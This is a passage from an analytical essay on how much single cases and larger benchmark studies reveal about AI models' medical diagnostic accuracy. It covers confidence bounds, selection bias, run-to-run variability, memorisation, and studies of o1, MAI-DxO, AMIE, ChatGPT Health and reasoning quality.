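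UCSF CODEX concludes that AI is not yet capable of independent diagnosis, which is far more than one patient's case can show. Manrai (2025), one of CaBot's creators, is more careful in the lecture slides *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, remarking after the episode, "so this is one (or two) cases".

### How far one result narrows the possibilities

Suppose a model correctly answers *n* independent vignettes picked at random, where *n* = 1 for a single vignette. If the model's true accuracy is *p*, the probability of this result is *p*^*n*. A common way to express what the result rules out is the one-sided 95% lower bound, the accuracy at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time. This bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

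| Correct answers, with no errors | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

One success therefore rules out only a model that is nearly always wrong. One failure is equally uninformative, since the true accuracy could still be as high as 95%. Errors also increase the number of cases needed to show high accuracy. A model that gets one case wrong needs 92 correct answers out of 93 to reach the same lower bound on accuracy as a model that gets 59 out of 59.

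The calculation assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the doctor cares about. Correct answers on fifty-nine textbook descriptions of pulmonary embolism would show that the model recognises textbook embolism, but would be weak evidence of how well it diagnoses breathless patients in general.

### Which results people hear about

The cases in viral posts are not a random sample. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of hard case right 30% of the time, and 20 people each try it on a different one. The chance that it gets all 20 wrong is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, so at least one person will almost certainly have a success to share, and on average six will. Readers who see only those successes will think the model is much better than it is.

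This selection removes most of the evidence a success would provide, and the Bayes factor measures the loss. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model is right 90% of the time or 30%. If someone chose one case in advance and promised to publish the result, a success would be three times as likely at the higher accuracy. That is a Bayes factor of three, which is modest but real evidence. If 20 people tried and one of the successful ones posted, at least one success was almost certain at either accuracy. The Bayes factor is then about one, and the reader learns almost nothing about how accurate the model is.

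Failures spread in the same way. If a model is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one user will see it fail is 64% with 20 users and 99% with 100.

Even careful researchers may select for failure to find weak points. For their test of easy questions, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began by collecting models' mistakes that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a mistake look absurd, a criterion they call "Shock Value". Because they publish these rules, readers can take the selection into account. A person who posts one funny mistake has usually selected it in a similar way without saying so.

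### Why success on one patient predicts so little about the next

Medical educators faced this problem when they examined students on one or two long cases. A student who did well with one patient often did badly with the next, even when the cases looked similar. Success depended heavily on knowing about the particular disease, and less on a general skill of diagnosis. Educators call this case specificity, and it is a major reason why modern examinations use many short cases.

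They measure the problem with reliability, a number between 0 and 1. It estimates how closely candidates' scores would agree if the same people took a second, equivalent examination. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as an examination gets longer. If one case has reliability *r*, then *k* cases have reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one case has a reliability of 0.1, ten cases together reach only 0.53. Thirty-six cases reach 0.8 (3.6 divided by 4.5), a common target for examinations with serious consequences. If single cases were twice as reliable, at 0.2, sixteen would be enough. The formula applies to any score that adds up many noisy judgements. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how models and people understand abstract concepts, uses it to estimate how closely two full panels of human raters would agree.

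Reliability describes how well an examination distinguishes between candidates, so these numbers are relevant to finding the best of several models. The lower bounds in the table are relevant to judging the accuracy of one model. One case is far too few for either purpose.

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) offers some evidence that language models are no less prone to case specificity than students, even though they have read about nearly every disease. It scored how similar models' diagnostic reasoning was across pairs of cases, using models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. The average similarity was 0.475 for pairs within a cluster of related cases and 0.472 for pairs from different clusters. None of the 15 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This suggests that a doctor who watched one of these models reason through one patient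 would learn little about how it would organise its reasoning for a similar patient, though the similarity score may have been too crude to pick up real consistency.

### The same case, asked again

A model can also give different answers to the same case. It normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found varying results even with the randomness turned off. One cause is that servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic.

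*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) shows how a stable average score can hide changes in individual answers. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions with identical settings. Its overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but all five runs gave the same answer on only 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the question set and on whether the model had to find the evidence itself. Some of these differences were harmless, because an answer could list several diagnoses and two different lists could earn the same score. Even so, someone demonstrating the model with a single run of one question might easily have published an answer that the next run would not repeat.

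Running the same case again sometimes changes whether the diagnosis is right. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) ran Doctorina, a clinical AI system, twice on 150 primary-care cases. In 22 of them, its first-choice diagnosis was right on one run and not on the other. Technical failures explain a few of these, but in 17 both runs produced a valid diagnosis. Two people who each ran one of those cases once could therefore have truthfully reported opposite results.

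The changes can be larger when a model acts as well as answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open models place orders in a simulated hospital record system, repeating each task five times. At a typical temperature, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the 50 tasks, and in every one of those its orders varied across the five runs. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 22 of the 43, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the score alone would not have revealed the variation. The researchers warn that these rates do not carry over to other models, and a leading model might be much steadier.

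### The same case in other words

Rewording a case can affect a model's answer more than repeating it. In 2025 a doctor gave CaBot two accounts of the emergency in which Matthew Williams lost part of his bowel. The first was a loose retelling of the bike ride, the dinner, the pain and the vomiting. CaBot invented laboratory values, examination findings and a CT report, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. The second was the formal summary by the doctors who had treated him. This time CaBot seems to have invented nothing and diagnosed a blocked small intestine, possibly from a twist. The problem was in the large intestine, but CaBot's advice to involve surgeons early was right. A report of only one attempt would have made CaBot look dangerous or useful, depending on which attempt it described.

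Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, Dubois describes asking ChatGPT about two made-up symptoms and getting lists of advice without any questions. When Dubois began by telling it to ask all the necessary questions before responding, it started asking for the facts a clinician would want. Farag's cough prompt contained a similar instruction, but none of the eight models followed it. The wording, the model or chance may explain the difference, and Dubois doesn't report the version of ChatGPT or the number of attempts.

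Extra details can also change an answer when they should not. Dubois reports that in a test of ChatGPT Health, the system tended to treat a case as less urgent when the vignette included a relative's opinion, such as a husband's guess that the problem was a muscle strain. Normand and colleagues cite an experiment that changed licensing-exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the above". The accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in one example from 85% to 60%.

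Translating a case also rewords it, so someone who has seen a model solve one in English still needs to test the model in Spanish or Hindi before recommending it to patients who would describe their symptoms in those languages.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models stay correct when questions are repeated and reworded. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the average fell to 86%. This is a general test, and problems interpreting images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so neither score estimates how reliable a model is on written vignettes. But the gap shows that a model that nearly always succeeds on one try can still fail when someone asks again in slightly different words.

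A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Eleven models failed the cough vignette every time in March 2026. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied a related kind of consistency in ten leading models. They asked each model to write something with a given property, such as a flawed explanation, and then to judge whether its own text had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had identified. Ten models are too few to establish a general law, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a doctor can check a diagnosis just by asking the model for it again.

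### Cases the model may have seen before

A model may name the right disease because the answer was in its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, and published case reports usually end with the diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of the models they tested may include some of the journal's cases along with their answers. They found similar performance on cases too recent to be in the training data, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for their overall results but does not rule it out for any single older case.

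CaBot's appearance in the journal avoided the problem of a model learning from earlier discussion of a case, because its answer was published in the same article as the case. Farag described the cough vignette on LinkedIn after the first test, so by March 2026 a model could have learned from the discussion that enalapril was a trap, though nothing shows that Gemini did. Polevikov credits Gemini's success to its tendency to check the timeline first. Testing it on a new vignette with the same structure but a different drug would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

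A model that can search the web can look up the case report while it answers, so it doesn't need to have memorised the case. The vignette may also give the diagnosis away. Buckley and colleagues tested CaBot on referral letters for 72 patients with mysterious illnesses, and its first-choice diagnosis was correct for 35 (49%). In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, it was correct for six (23%).

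Keeping test questions unpublished gives some protection against a model having seen them in training. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them. Someone demonstrating a model's ability on one case can similarly write a new vignette or, with the patient's permission, use a recent unpublished case.

### When one case is strong evidence

A single case can refute a claim about all cases. If a company had advertised in September 2025 that leading chatbots never confuse the order of events in a patient's history, the responses to Farag's cough prompt would have disproved it. That refutation depends only on an undisputed fact in the vignette, that the cough came before the drug. The same responses could not prove that the models are unable to recognise silent reflux, because the prompt never established that the patient had it.

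One case can also prove that something is possible. ChatGPT's suggestion to Williams shows that a chatbot can offer a patient a helpful idea that eight clinicians did not. A correct answer is stronger evidence of ability when luck is less likely to have produced it. A model that picks at random from five options will be right 20% of the time. A model that correctly names one rare disease out of thousands, with no options to choose from, almost certainly used information in the case, provided that it had not already seen the answer. This shows that the model can make the diagnosis, but not how often it does.

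People who judge a model by its reasoning can learn more from one case than whether the diagnosis was right. If the model blames enalapril for a cough that began before the patient took the drug, they have found a specific fault and can look for it in other cases by varying the drug and the dates. A hospital might reasonably suspend a chatbot that told one patient to stop a necessary medicine, before anyone knows how often it gives such advice, because the harm could be serious and checking takes little effort. But the hospital would still need many more cases to find out whether the fault is common.

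### What a demonstration should disclose

Readers can weigh a demonstration properly only if the person who publishes it includes:

- the full prompt and any later messages, with the model's version, its settings and whether it could search the web
- the number of runs, and whether the demonstrator fixed that number in advance
- every answer, including the failures
- how the demonstrator chose the case, how many others they tried, and whether the case had appeared online
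- the reference answer, who decided on it and what evidence supports it
- any financial interest in the result

Polevikov discloses more than most people who post such cases. He publishes the prompt, names the models and offers Farag's recordings of the runs to anyone who asks. But he gives the number of runs only for Grok, so readers cannot tell whether "100%" failure for the other models means two runs or fifty.

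An adequate note on the woman with the swollen calf could be very short: "We wrote this vignette ourselves and tried no others. We planned 20 runs, each in a new chat with web search off, on the version named above. The model answered pulmonary embolism 19 times and pneumonia once. All 20 answers are attached." A reader could conclude from these numbers, with 95% confidence, that this version gives the right label for this exact wording at least 78% of the time.

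## How far accuracy on many cases vouches for the next answer

One correct answer rules out only a hopeless model, but several hundred graded answers can measure a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points. Researchers have published results on this scale, some of which include doctors' answers to the same cases. For anyone who holds the track-record view, these results are the main reason to believe a model's answer about the woman with the swollen calf. How strongly they support that answer depends on what the graders counted as correct and on whether her case resembles the test cases.

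### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 series with hundreds of physicians. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

The experiment with the most cases used 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the series in which CaBot later appeared. An early release of the model, o1-preview, wrote a differential diagnosis for each, and two physicians compared it with the published answer. The correct disease was on the list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%. Counting near misses raises the figure for the same answers to 97.9%, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary of the *Science* version. The model did almost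 as well on conferences published after its training data ended (73.5%) as on earlier ones (79.8%), so memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

Four smaller experiments compared the model's answers with doctors' scores from earlier studies. On five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference tools and 41% for doctors who also had GPT-4. On six diagnostic vignettes never released publicly, the model scored 97% and doctors 74%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model estimated the probability of common diseases about as well as GPT-4 had. On 20 teaching cases, its written reasoning earned nearly perfect marks on the R-IDEA rubric, but it did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that doctors must not miss.

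The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients, chosen at random, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It used each record as it stood at three points: on arrival, after a physician's first assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) and o1 each wrote a differential from the same text. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually could not guess. A list earned credit if it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

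| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

For the middle stage, the 2024 version, which covered 79 cases, gives 69.6% for o1 and 60.8% and 50.6% for the physicians.

This experiment is the best single piece of evidence for the track-record view because hospital staff wrote the notes as part of their normal work, and the doctors in the comparison answered the same questions about the same patients.

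### Long lists and borrowed doctors

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, Allen Li argues that readers have made too much of the gap between 89% and 34%.

Part of the complaint is about scoring. The prompt set no limit on the length of the model's list, and a correct diagnosis earned full credit wherever it appeared. On a subset of 101 conferences, the model's first choice was right 66.3% of the time, and one of its first ten was right 81.2% of the time. The marking of the management vignettes rewards length even more. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, spreads 19 points over 22 items and deducts nothing for needless or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford food. In one of the conference cases, the graders rated the model's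 plan "helpful" even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

Long answers probably explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4 also tends to write at length and scored only 42% on the same management vignettes.

Li also objects that in five of the six experiments the doctors' scores came from earlier studies with other graders. If the new graders were a little more generous, the model would look better than it is. Li adds in the summary that the doctors had faced different cases, but this is wrong for the management vignettes, because Brodeur and colleagues reused the same five. The objection about graders still holds, except for the emergency patients.

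Li points out that o1's lead over the better physician shrank between triage and admission. At triage o1 found the diagnosis for nine more patients, and at admission for two more, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Li takes this to mean that the model has an edge mainly when information is scarce, and remarks that no decision in an emergency department depends on the triage list alone. A model that lists many possibilities would gain most when little is known, but the lead might have shrunk anyway, because any two competent diagnosticians will tend to agree once the scans and blood tests are back. Li also calls the model and the doctors "equivalent at admission", but 76 patients are too few to establish that, and the second physician was still nine patients behind the model.

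The researchers are more cautious than much of the coverage. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors spend more effort deciding who needs treatment first and where to send people than reaching the final diagnosis. In a passage of the *Science* version that Li quotes, they warn that existing benchmarks may overstate how well models do with messy data. Narang interviewed Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, in June 2026 for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* Rodman stated the basic claim modestly, saying that the models' diagnostic performance is not just an artefact of vignettes and holds up with real clinical data. The emergency results support that. Rodman did not discuss the marking of long lists.

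### Newer systems and other patients

OpenAI has replaced o1 several times. Most later results also show an advantage over doctors, though its size varies a great deal with how researchers measure it.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models, requests evidence step by step instead of receiving the whole case at once, and the simulation adds up the estimated cost of the tests. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that it diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The peer-reviewed paper came out in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports 83% for complex cases and 80% for a separate set of emergency cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose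 ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The system's score hardly moved between the announcement and the paper, so the change from "four times" to "twice" must come mostly from the physicians' side of the comparison or from how people described it. Microsoft plans a hospital study but has no results from patients yet.

Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on inpatients at Chris Hani Baragwanath, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists studied 300 patients' records and agreed on a reference answer for each. The models received the notes, laboratory results and scans. On average, every model's diagnoses scored higher than those the ward doctors had recorded. The ward doctors' diagnosis was better than that of GPT-5.1,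 the best of the ten models, in at most 18% of cases.

A jury of three language models did most of the scoring, and all three were also being tested. The researchers found no sign that any of them favoured its own answers, and the jury agreed with the original specialists more closely than a second panel of specialists did. The choice of patients is a bigger concern when applying the scores elsewhere. The researchers left out patients whose records lacked an essential test, such as a suspected stroke without a brain scan, and they picked 161 of the 300 because the models and the ward disagreed sharply. The models kept their lead on the other 139. The two Claude models accepted at most 100 images at a time, so they answered for only about 65% of patients, and the averages exclude the rest.

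In primary care, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* compares eight physicians in Poland with Doctorina and four general models on 150 invented consultations. Most of its authors work for Doctorina's maker. The physicians and models had to ask their own questions. The physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference answer 57% of the time. The general models ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78.7% for Kimi K3, and Doctorina reached 82%. If graders also accept the alternatives on the reference differential, the physicians score 85%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 82% and Gemini at 78.7%. Many of the physicians' errors under the stricter grading were therefore diagnoses that the reference panel thought reasonable.

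Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, has had the most realistic test. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 people type their complaint to it before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis of the 98 who had kept the appointment. AMIE's list included that diagnosis for 90% of them but ranked it first for only 56%. Physicians who did not know which list was whose rated AMIE's about as highly as the clinicians', though they found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. But the clinicians had received AMIE's suggestions before the visit, which may have influenced both their own lists and the diagnosis recorded in the chart. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients.

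### What the vignette leaves out

In most of these tests, the model worked from findings that someone else had gathered. At home, the woman with the swollen calf might type that she can't catch her breath, feels panicky and has slept badly since her operation. She might not mention the calf, because she expects a leg to swell after knee surgery. A good model would ask about her legs, but a score on complete vignettes doesn't measure how often a model would do so.

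Hospital notes have a subtler form of the same problem. When a doctor suspects an embolism and orders a CT scan of the lung arteries, a model can infer the suspicion from the order. By admission, the record contains much of the staff's own reasoning, so o1's 81.6% at that stage partly reflects how well the staff had done. Rodman told Narang that models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources", but poor at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, phoning colleagues and searching old records.

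Even the complaint listed on a patient's chart can be wrong. Two people had to leave the AMIE study because theirs was not what they wanted to discuss.

A 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* separates the model's accuracy from the user's. The researchers gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 members of the public and asked them whether and where they would seek care. They randomly assigned participants to consult a language model or use whatever they normally would. According to Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the models gave accurate diagnoses and advice when the researchers entered the scenarios directly, but accuracy dropped dramatically when members of the public supplied the information. Some users left out details or misread the first reply. The models also contributed by focusing on a single term or responding inconsistently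 to similar symptoms.

A model can thus have very different accuracy rates on the same scenarios with and without a human user, and only the rate with a user is relevant to a patient at home. The participants were acting out a script, so real patients might do worse because they have no list of relevant facts, or better because they have the actual symptoms. AMIE's results suggest that a model can avoid some of the loss in accuracy by leading the interview. It asks questions based on the diagnoses it is considering, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections before it suggests anything. But AMIE's patients were an easier group than the general public. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and people whose records did not list English as their primary language.

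### Sixty vignettes, two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. Within days, clinicians were testing whether it could tell people how urgently they needed care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in the *Peer Review File* for their *Nature Medicine* paper that they ran 60 vignettes in 16 versions each. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, the obstacles to getting care, and whether the text included a remark that might bias the reader, such as a false reassurance. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department at once. In clear emergencies, it picked too low a level 52% of the time.

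That figure was widely reported, but it comes from 64 responses about two illnesses. For a worsening asthma attack, 28 of 32 responses were not urgent enough. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 of 32 were not urgent enough. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Its measured failure rate in emergencies is therefore 88%, 52%, 16% or zero, depending on which emergencies are counted. The asthma failure is still serious, because a person who followed that advice could have stopped breathing at home.

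A reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had in effect asked 60 questions many times over, because most of the variations hardly affected the answers. A margin of error calculated as if the 960 responses were independent tests would be far too narrow.

Only the biasing remark made a difference, and the researchers found this effect only in edge cases, where the physicians who set the reference answers had accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different level with the remark, compared with 3.3% without it. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. A record built only from clear cases would not have shown this weakness.

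Missing findings lowered accuracy more. ChatGPT Health was right in 77.9% of responses when the vignette included test results, vital signs or examination findings, and in 54.6% when it gave only symptoms, which are usually all that someone typing at home has.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects to the exam-like prompt, which demanded a single letter and banned clarifying questions. The study tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, both in that format and as messages a patient might write. The results do not all favour natural conversation. In one comparison, free-text answers did slightly worse, and patient-style messages with a forced choice did best. Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that a forced choice leaves no room for hedged advice, but they doubt that real users, whose messages are less complete, would get better results.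 Real users' messages could settle this, but the researchers had none.

### How a good average misleads about one answer

Suppose that a system is right on 95% of common presentations and 50% of rare ones, and that a tenth of the cases in its test are rare. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

The system makes 95 errors in 1,000 cases, so its overall accuracy is 90.5%. But 50 of those errors fall on the 100 patients with rare presentations. The overall figure is therefore far too high for those patients, whose cases it gets right only 50% of the time, and a little too low for the other 900, for whom its accuracy is 95%.

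Average accuracy also changes with the mix of patients, even if the system stays the same. At a referral hospital where 40% of presentations are rare, the system would be right 77% of the time. If a doctor consults it only when puzzled, half the presentations might be rare, and it would be right 72.5% of the time.

The accuracy figure that applies also depends on which diagnosis the system gives. As a simplified example, suppose the system must choose between two diseases, one common and one rare. In 1,000 cases it names the common disease 905 times and is right in 855 of them, or 94%. It names the rare disease 95 times and is right in 50, or 53%. A doctor who knew only the overall accuracy would trust both answers equally.

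Real errors are just as uneven. In the Polish consultations, five AI systems each gave a wrong first diagnosis in 18% to 33% of the 150 cases. If every case had been equally hard and the systems had erred independently, all five would have been wrong in fewer than one case and right in about 34. In fact, all five were wrong in eight and right in 70. The physicians also missed seven of those eight. Shared training data or faulty reference answers may explain some of this overlap, but it mostly suggests that some cases are easy for everyone and that nearly everyone gets a few wrong. Averages over different tasks also hide weaknesses, which is why Rao and colleagues, in an interview with Medical Economics, defend a score that penalises uneven performance.

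To adjust the average accuracy for a particular patient, the doctor must know which group the patient belongs to. This is the reference class problem in practice. Sometimes an unusual case is easy to spot. Fever and tiny red spots after a hip operation, for example, do not fit an ordinary clot. But a rare disease can look exactly like a common one, and then the doctor learns the patient's group only after the diagnosis. A table of accuracy by final disease is therefore of limited use at the bedside. The doctor needs accuracy figures grouped by what is known when asking the model, such as the symptoms, the patient's age, the tests already done and who wrote the account.

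The emergency experiment breaks down o1's accuracy by only one feature, the stage of care. A doctor who asks o1 about someone who has just arrived should expect about 67% accuracy, not 82%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the mathematician Wei Xing complains that the experiment gives no such breakdown by the patient's age, language or symptoms. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 patients. If most of them were elderly or described their symptoms in a second language, 67% would be much too high an estimate for such patients.

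Narrow groups contain few patients. If four of the 76 had resembled the woman with the new knee and o1 had been right about all four, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy for such patients would be only 47%. Statisticians often compromise by treating the broad group's accuracy as if it were a certain number of extra cases. If the hospital counts o1's 67% at triage as 20 cases, or about 13.4 correct answers, adding the four successes gives 17.4 out of 24, an estimate of about 73%. As more patients like her arrive, their results increasingly determine the estimate. The choice of 20 is a judgement about how much accuracy varies between groups, and a hospital can base it on data only if it has tested the model in many groups.

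### Comparisons that would show whether a record transfers

The clearest test would give one model several accounts of the same patients: a vignette, the unedited notes, and what the patient typed before a clinician asked any questions. Any difference in accuracy would then come from how the case was described. If the model was right about 90% of the vignettes and 85% of the patients' own messages, its published accuracy on vignettes would be a fair guide for people using it at home. If it was right about only 60% of the messages, the published figure would be nearly useless to them, though it might still help a doctor who writes good summaries.

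A second hospital could test the same version of the model on consecutive patients, including those with incomplete records. It should choose the patient groups in advance and compare the model's accuracy in each group with the first hospital's results. If accuracy is the same in every group, such as breathless surgical patients, then any difference in overall accuracy comes from the mix of patients, and the arithmetic above can correct for it. If the model does worse with the same kind of patient in the second hospital, reweighting the first hospital's results won't correct for the difference.

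When a model is compared with doctors, the doctors need to see the same information and be graded alongside it. The two lists of diagnoses should also be equally long, and Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues cut AMIE's and the clinicians' lists to the same length. Deducting a mark for each needless test would answer Li's complaint about the management vignettes.

A model's own score does not show whether doctors do better with it than without it. On the management vignettes, doctors who used GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial with clinical officers at 16 primary-care facilities in Kenya. A trial like this tests the model together with the clinicians who use it and the notes they write, all of which the next patient will depend on.

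All of these results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test of ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026 and tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. A hospital that relies on such results therefore needs to know which version was tested, and to repeat at least part of the test after each update.

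## Right answers reached for wrong reasons

A test that scores only labels gives the phantom-scan answer the same mark as the soundly reasoned embolism answer. The reasoning view's objection to such tests depends on two claims. The first is that right labels often come with unsound reasoning, and the second is that unsound reasoning predicts later mistakes. Researchers have measured how often the first happens in several ways, but they have hardly tested the second.

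### GPT-4 and the picture quiz

The best-known measurement comes from *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The 207 test questions came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a picture, such as a rash or a CT scan, and five possible answers.

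The prompt told GPT-4V to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, each in a separate section. Nine physicians then graded the sections on questions from their own specialties, with access to the journal's answer and explanation. They marked each section correct, partially correct if it missed a minor detail or skipped a step, or incorrect if it described something absent from the image or got the medicine badly wrong.

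GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they worked from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers had a flaw in at least one section: the description of the image (27.2%), the medical knowledge (8.9%) or the reasoning (12.4%).

The image errors are irrelevant to a written vignette. The percentages correspond to 169 right answers, of which 15 had a flaw in the knowledge section and 21 in the reasoning section. Depending on how many answers had both flaws, 12% to 21% of the right answers had a flaw that could also occur in a text-only case. Savage and colleagues' 18%, from written examination questions, falls within that range.

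Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When other internists regraded 34 of the questions, agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) was 0.47 for the image section, 0.56 for knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more of the quiz correctly also found more flaws, so those who scored lower may have missed some. The 35.5% figure also seems to include sections that were only partly wrong.

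Wu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that GPT-4 could reach the correct diagnosis "for incorrect reasons" in up to a third of cases, but the grades show only that the explanation contained an error. GPT-4V may have reached its answer without relying on the faulty part.

### Comparing a model's reasons with the doctors' reasons

Grading by hand is slow, so Wu and colleagues automated it for MedCaseReasoning, their collection of case-report vignettes. OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a vignette and listed the reasons the doctors had given for their diagnosis. Physicians checked 100 of the cases and judged these reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

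The researchers then had o4-mini check which of those reasons appeared in the tested model's chain of thought. The score for one case is

recall = (doctors' reasons that the model also gives) / (all the doctors' reasons),

and the overall score is the average across 897 test cases. A physician who reviewed 89 of the automated decisions agreed with 84.

In one case, a patient became psychotic after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder that makes copper build up in the body. The doctors ruled out a return of the disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other medical conditions or drug use. They diagnosed schizophrenia. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ruled out only the return of Wilson disease, so its recall for the case was one out of three. It answered that the transplant had led to the psychosis.

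DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%, and named the right disease on the first try in 32% of cases. Its recall score covers both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that about a third of the reasoning was missing when the model was right. Each model tried every case ten times, and the researchers graded the reasoning from a right answer if there was one and from a wrong answer otherwise. DeepSeek-R1 failed all ten tries in 52% of cases, so more than half of the reasoning in its average led to a wrong diagnosis.

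Recall also measures only omissions, so a model that gave all the doctors' reasons and added an invented CT scan would get full marks. Longer chains of thought tended to score higher, as expected when irrelevant or false statements lose no marks. A case report records how particular doctors explained a diagnosis they already knew, so a model could lose marks for sound reasoning that differs from theirs.

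Wu and colleagues found that models with higher recall were generally more accurate (a correlation of 0.71). This is a comparison between models, and stronger models may simply do better on both measures, so it doesn't show whether a given model's answers are less reliable when reasons are missing. Even between models, higher recall didn't always mean higher accuracy. MedReason-8B recalled fewer reasons than Llama-3.1-8B (41% against 45%) but was right more often on the first try (25% against 16%).

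The researchers also trained three small models on the doctors' reasoning. Relative to their starting scores, recall rose by 41% on average and accuracy by 29%. This gives some support to the reasoning view, but the training also showed the models about 13,000 new cases with their diagnoses, which might have raised accuracy by itself.

Leaving out a finding matters more when that finding separates two similar diseases. One small model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, in a patient who had adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look very similar. The doctors had noticed that the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened whenever the fever spiked, which distinguished the two diseases, but the model's reasoning left this out.

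### Taking away the evidence

A tester can look for shortcuts without grading the model's written explanation, by changing the question so that a shortcut and sound reasoning lead to different answers. The simplest change is to remove the evidence the answer should depend on.

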